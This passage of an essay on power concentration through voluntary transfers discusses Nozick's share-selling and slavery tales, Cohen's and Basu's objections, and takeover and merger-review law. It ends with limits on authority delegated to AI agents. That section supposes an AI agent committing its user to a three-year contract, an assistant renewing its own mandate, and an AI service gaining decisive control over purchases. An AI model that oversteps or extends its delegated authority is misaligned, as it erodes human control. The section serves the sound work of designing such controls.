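People who sell shares later therefore forbid resale to anyone who already holds more than a certain number. They do not set the limit very low, because a stricter one would reduce the price. Ownership gradually spreads until almost everyone has sold most of the rights in themselves to many small shareholders. Shareholders then have to attend endless meetings, with separate ones to decide matters such as each person's hairstyle. At a three-day convention, people trade until each of them owns exactly one share in each right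 over every person, including themselves. A single meeting can then decide everything for everyone, with one vote each. Nozick remarks that the result is recognisably a modern democratic state.

In this story, voluntary sales first produce masters and later leave nobody in sole charge, but spreading the shares doesn't give anyone back control over her own life. Nozick makes this point again in the Tale of the Slave, where he describes nine cases and asks at which step you stopped being a slave. A master gradually becomes kinder, then hands his power to his 10,000 other slaves. In the eighth case, they look at your ballot only if they are tied. In the ninth, they count it along with theirs, but it still changes the result only when they are tied. If each of them voted at random, that would happen about 0.8% of the time.

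The Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) presents the share-selling story as a warning that expanding government power inevitably leads to violations of rights. Nozick himself says the state in the story could arise without any blatant violation of rights. But he also says that if such a story depends on everyone's consent and some real person would refuse, the institution it describes is unjust, unless another just history could have produced it.

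Nozick considers a boycott as another route to such a state. Its supporters refuse to deal with anyone who stays out, so the disadvantage of staying out grows as more people join. He regards this as legitimate, since everyone can still refuse, but expects it to fail because members could profit by breaking the boycott in secret. The management company that signed up Carl, Dora and Emil did not have this problem because its contracts were permanent.

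### People who never signed

The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the Chamberlain example in the 1970s and developed his criticism in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). A fan who pays 25 cents is thinking about the game and may not consider the power that a very rich man could gain over her and her children. She might keep her money if she foresaw it. So her agreement to the payment is not agreement to everything that follows from many such payments.

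*Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) offers a test for this. A series of deals is fair if people start with equal access to information and an equal ability to refuse. Earlier deals may then reduce someone's later opportunities, as long as that person made them knowingly. Ben's sale passes this test if he knew what his vote was worth when he sold it. Carl's case is harder because, by the time Ada approached him, his vote had already lost influence through a deal he had no part in.

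Cohen's other objection concerns such outsiders. Nozick says that people who don't take part still have their own shares. Cohen replies that what a share can do for its owner depends on what everyone else holds. Dora, for example, kept her vote, but it could no longer affect any decision once Ada had bought Ben's and Carl's. *Nozick's Entitlement Theory of Justice* similarly points out that people who trade voluntarily presumably don't injure themselves but may injure others.

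Libertarians can answer that almost everything we do changes other people's options. Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how attractive everyone is. The most attractive pair marry each other, then the next pair, and so on. The last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick says they still choose voluntarily, because everyone before them acted within their rights. If losing an option gave someone a veto, nobody could marry without permission from everyone else who had hoped to marry the same person.

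Vetoes also don't free people from each other's power. Rae (1975) argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that a universal right of consent is logically impossible, and that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to others' authority. If Dora could veto Ben's sale, for example, she would be deciding what Ben may do with his vote.

But the comparison with marriage is weak in one respect. Dora loses protection against decisions that bind her, because Ada can now make her pay for a roof she doesn't want, whereas a disappointed suitor loses the chance of a relationship that the other person was always free to refuse. A vote is a power over other people, so the right to sell it is less obvious than a fan's right to spend 25 cents.

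It also matters what Ben owned in the first place. *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) observes that the property rights under which Chamberlain became rich always included a duty to pay taxes at rates set by law. It finds no coherent reason in Nozick for calling that duty unjust while accepting the rest of those rights. Similarly, if the house rules had always tied votes to the flats, stopping Ben from selling his vote would take away nothing he had.

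Nozick himself accepts a limit on what someone may acquire through a series of legitimate purchases. Nobody may buy up all the drinkable water, even from willing sellers, if this leaves others worse off than if nobody could own it. He applies this limit to things but not to power. But he also remarks that Locke should have been uncomfortable with a theory that avoids domination only by luck. Nozick's own theory has this problem, since in his story whether anyone is dominated depends on who happens to buy the shares.

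### When one deal is harmless and a thousand are not

Dora can identify the sales that hurt her, but in a large group, each deal may have an effect too small for anyone to notice. *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu, 2007) shows how all the deals together can still leave everyone worse off.

Until the 1930s, many American employers made workers sign a promise not to join a union, known as a yellow-dog contract. Suppose that a firm has 100 workers and pays an extra 10 a week to anyone who signs. Each signature weakens the union slightly, which costs every other worker 0.2 a week, too little to notice. If one worker signs, she gains 10 and nobody else sees any difference. But if all 100 sign, each gains 10 and loses 99 × 0.2, or 19.8. (The numbers are invented.)

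If the law bans these contracts, allowing a first exception looks like a pure improvement, as does allowing a second. But after 100 exceptions, everybody is worse off than under the ban. Basu concludes that the government can respect everyone's preferences and still forbid the whole class of contracts, as the United States did with yellow-dog contracts in 1932. He justifies the ban by the harm to other workers, especially those who care most about keeping their rights. On this view, the worker who signs is not a victim, since she wanted the money. Basu adds that his argument shows only what is logically possible, and that someone would still have to show that real labour markets work this way.

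### Rights over oneself

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void even if it hurts nobody else. He reasoned that society lets people run their own lives because it values their freedom, and someone who sells himself into slavery gives up that freedom. In 1848, as Basu notes, Mill had relied on a more practical argument, that people are poor judges of their own interests over very long periods. That argument also counts against permanent transfers of much smaller rights, such as a vote, because the person giving it up has little idea what the group will be deciding in 40 years.

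The economist David Ellerman argues in *Property and Contract in Economics* (1992) that people cannot transfer their capacity for responsible action even if they want to. If an employer orders a worker to commit a crime and the worker obeys, the courts hold the worker responsible too. Ellerman thinks workers are just as responsible for what they do in lawful work. He therefore considers an employment contract as invalid as a contract of slavery, because the capacity it is supposed to transfer stays with the worker. He would replace employment with self-employment and worker-owned firms.

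One of his reviewers objected that the law has long made employers liable for what their employees do at work, which doesn't fit Ellerman's account. Ellerman's argument may also protect workers from a master, but it doesn't rule out buying up shares or voting tokens. Carl can't hand over his ability to think about the roof, but he can hand over the power to have his opinion counted, and then Ada really does decide.

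Libertarians disagree about whether people may sell themselves into slavery. Nozick believed a free system would allow this, and Walter Block agrees, while Murray Rothbard considered voluntary slavery a contradiction in terms. Many readers think Nozick based his theory on self-ownership, an interpretation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces mainly to Cohen. If people own themselves as they own a car, it is hard to say why they may not sell themselves.

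### What it costs to forbid a deal

Restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In a 1960 case about a car sale, an American court wrote that freedom of contract is best suited to parties who are roughly equal economically. Basu warns against turning this into a rule. If courts regularly cancelled contracts between rich and poor people, the rich would stop signing them, and the poor would find it harder to get loans and jobs. He also believes that India's strict rules on dismissing workers have harmed its economy. A maker of fashion clothes, whose sales rise and fall quickly, may not start a business if it cannot agree with its workers on easier terms for ending their employment.

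The shop owner and her worker would also lose if the law stopped him from selling her the choice of his task each morning. They would have 35 a day less to share, and the ban would protect nobody else.

Nozick would instead take away the state's power to hand out economic favours, which he argues is why rich people want influence over it. On his view, strengthening the state to protect it from the rich gives them more reason to want that influence. This is a serious objection to any limit that needs a powerful regulator, but Nozick's approach would not help Dora, who lost her influence to a neighbour without any state involvement.

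*What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) defends the Chamberlain argument against two other objections and concludes that there is still no rationale for redistribution. Even if that is right, it doesn't rule out limits on what people may sell. Such limits can prevent Ada from buying a majority of the votes without taking any of her money.

### Rights that nobody may sell

The simplest limit is to ban the sale of a right entirely. In the United States, anyone who pays or accepts money for a vote in a federal election risks up to five years in prison. The secret ballot helps enforce the ban because a buyer can't check how the seller voted.

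A ban on selling votes prevents a vote market in which the highest bidder becomes dictator. But it can leave the group worse off when a few people care far more than the rest, because a vote market can then do better than ordinary voting. The ban also doesn't stop groups from voting to hand over their authority, as Dora and Emil did when they put Carl in charge. To prevent that, a group has to make some questions impossible to decide by an ordinary vote, for example by requiring unanimity to change the voting rule.

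### Rights that come back

Another approach is to let people sell or lend a right but guarantee that they can take it back. Ordinary delegation works this way. Taking a right back causes few problems when the other side has invested nothing, but more when someone has paid for it. An investor will not pay a founder for a veto over the sale of the company if the founder can cancel the veto the next day.

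A right to cancel may also be worth little to a person acting alone. After all three owners signed with the management company, Dora received 1 a year. If she alone cancelled and went back to the caretaker, she would still get 1. If she and Emil both cancelled, they would get 6 each, so they need a way to cancel together.

Expiry dates return a right even to people who never cancel. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a shareholder's proxy (permission for someone else to vote her shares) lapses after three years unless it specifies a longer period. New York limits a voting trust, the device that Standard Oil's shareholders used, to ten years. Its members can extend it, but the extension binds only those who agree.

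When the contracts expire matters as much as how long they last. If the three owners' contracts expired in different years, each owner would have to renew while the other two were still bound. The company could then offer 1 to each of them, including Carl, who originally held out for 10. If all the contracts expired on the same day, Carl would regain his strong position, and the three could agree to refuse together.

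The boiler contract would also not produce a dictator if it expired every few years and returned Ada and Ben to equal weights. But they were honest only because an extreme claim reduced their later influence. As the expiry date approached, they would have less influence left to lose, and they would start to exaggerate again.

Delaware recently made it easier for companies to give away decision rights for long periods. Before going public in 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed that its board would need the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision. A pension fund that held shares sued. In February 2024 a Delaware court struck down most of the terms the fund had challenged, because state law leaves the management of a company to its board unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The legislature then changed the law, and since August 2024 a company has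 been able to promise a shareholder such vetoes in an ordinary contract.

In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling on Moelis because the fund had sued too late. Founders and investors can now be more certain that their deals will hold, but other shareholders are worse off. Changing a charter normally takes a shareholder vote, whereas a board can sign a contract by itself and bind shareholders who had no say in it.

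### Ceilings, thresholds and speed limits

The people in Nozick's story limited how many shares one person could buy. Company law more often lets a buyer exceed a threshold but makes doing so expensive. In Britain, anyone who acquires 30% of a listed company's votes must offer to buy all the other shares, at no less than the highest price they paid in the previous 12 months. The European Union requires its members to have a rule of this kind and lets each choose the threshold. The United States has no general rule like it.

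Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each. A buyer pays 12 each for 51 of them, or 612. He then uses his majority to move 400 of the company's value into his other businesses, which leaves each share worth 6. His shares and the diverted value are together worth 706, so he gains 94, while the other shareholders lose 4 on each of their 49 shares, or 196. If he had to offer 12 for all 100 shares, he would pay 1,200 for a company worth 1,000 to him, so he would not make the offer.

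This reduces the externality that made Ada's purchases so cheap, because the buyer has to pay the people he would otherwise ignore. It also prevents some useful takeovers, since a buyer who would run the company better may be able to afford only half of it.

Australia also limits how quickly a shareholder can gain control. Nobody may go above 20% of the votes in a listed company without making an offer to all shareholders or qualifying for an exception. One exception lets a shareholder who has held at least 19% for six months add up to 3 percentage points every six months. Someone who starts at 20% therefore needs about five years to pass 50%. That gives the other shareholders time to react, but the buyer never has to make them an offer. If only 60% of the votes are cast at meetings, the buyer needs just over 30% for a majority and can reach that in 18 months.

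A ceiling works only if the law counts everything that one party controls. The chain of holding companies described earlier let Ada control a factory with 13% of its value, and a ceiling on direct ownership would not have stopped her. Takeover rules therefore usually combine the holdings of people who act in concert.

### Judging a series of deals together

For both Basu's workers and the owners who signed separately, no single contract looks bad enough to stop. A regulator can deal with this by reviewing the whole series. In 2026, American companies had to report most mergers worth more than about $134 million, so a firm could make ten $50 million purchases without reporting any. Under their 2023 guidelines, the country's two competition authorities may examine a pattern of acquisitions as a whole. The chairman of one of them, the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed in February 2025 that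 the guidelines remained in force.

The commission had already brought such a case in 2023, when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners over its purchase of more than a dozen medical practices in Texas, which the commission said had driven up prices. In 2024 a judge let the case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners go ahead but dismissed the claims against the investment firm that had helped create the company.

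Under an Australian statute that took full effect in January 2026, a buyer working out whether it must notify the regulator of a purchase has to count similar businesses it bought in the previous three years. The main test is met if the buyer and its target have combined Australian sales of at least A$200 million a year and the target has at least A$50 million. If a buyer large enough to meet the first threshold takes over three similar firms within three years, each with sales of A$20 million, the third purchase needs approval because the firms' sales total A$60 million, although none of the purchases would have needed approval alone.

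Reviewing a series of deals together is the most direct response to a buyer who approaches people separately. But it can be unfair to the last seller, who may lose a deal that earlier sellers were free to make. The regulator must also guess what the series will lead to. Because a regulator who can block every deal has a lot of power herself, the people she turns down need a right to appeal to a court.

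### Limits on AI agents

All of these limits could apply to the authority people give AI agents. Suppose Ben writes a mandate for the assistant that votes for him at house meetings. The assistant may vote on repairs but not on changes to the voting rules, so it can't help vote away the owners' authority. The mandate ends at the annual meeting, and only Ben can renew it. If the assistant could renew its own mandate, the expiry date would have as little effect as the one on the Curve token lock that Convex keeps renewing.

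Ben also needs a spending cap. A limit of 500 per payment still lets the assistant make a hundred payments, so he should limit the yearly total as well. The cap should count everything the assistant commits him to. The café agent Mona signed a three-year electricity contract whose monthly bills might each have looked harmless. Ben could forbid contracts that last longer than the mandate, but he would then miss some discounts for long contracts and have to approve more requests himself. If he gets too many, he may stop reading them.

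Ben's mandate can't prevent one company from running several owners' assistants. For that, the house needs a cap on the votes each operator may cast, counting all copies of its assistant together. An operator limited to two of the five votes is no longer a dictator, but it still has a Banzhaf index of one half, the same as Ada had after her first purchase. A cap of one vote would lower the index to one fifth, but then only one owner could vote through any given company's assistant. The others would have to use a different company's assistant or attend the meeting.

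Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider setting a minimum number of people in every decisive coalition for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They also recommend tracking who belongs to these coalitions over many years because, as with a series of mergers, the individual changes may not look alarming.

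In the example of the ten managers, the AI service became a dictator once it held six approvals. Suppose the firm requires at least three approvals for any purchase to come from people. A purchase the service approves then needs three of the four remaining managers to approve it too. If all votes are equally likely to be yes or no, each manager's vote decides the result about 19% of the time, up from zero. The drawback is that the firm must keep at least three people with the time and knowledge to judge its purchases.

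The service could still block every purchase, because four managers cannot supply six approvals. To remove this veto as well, the firm would have to limit the service to four approvals. The six managers who kept theirs could then approve a purchase on their own, but only if they all agreed.
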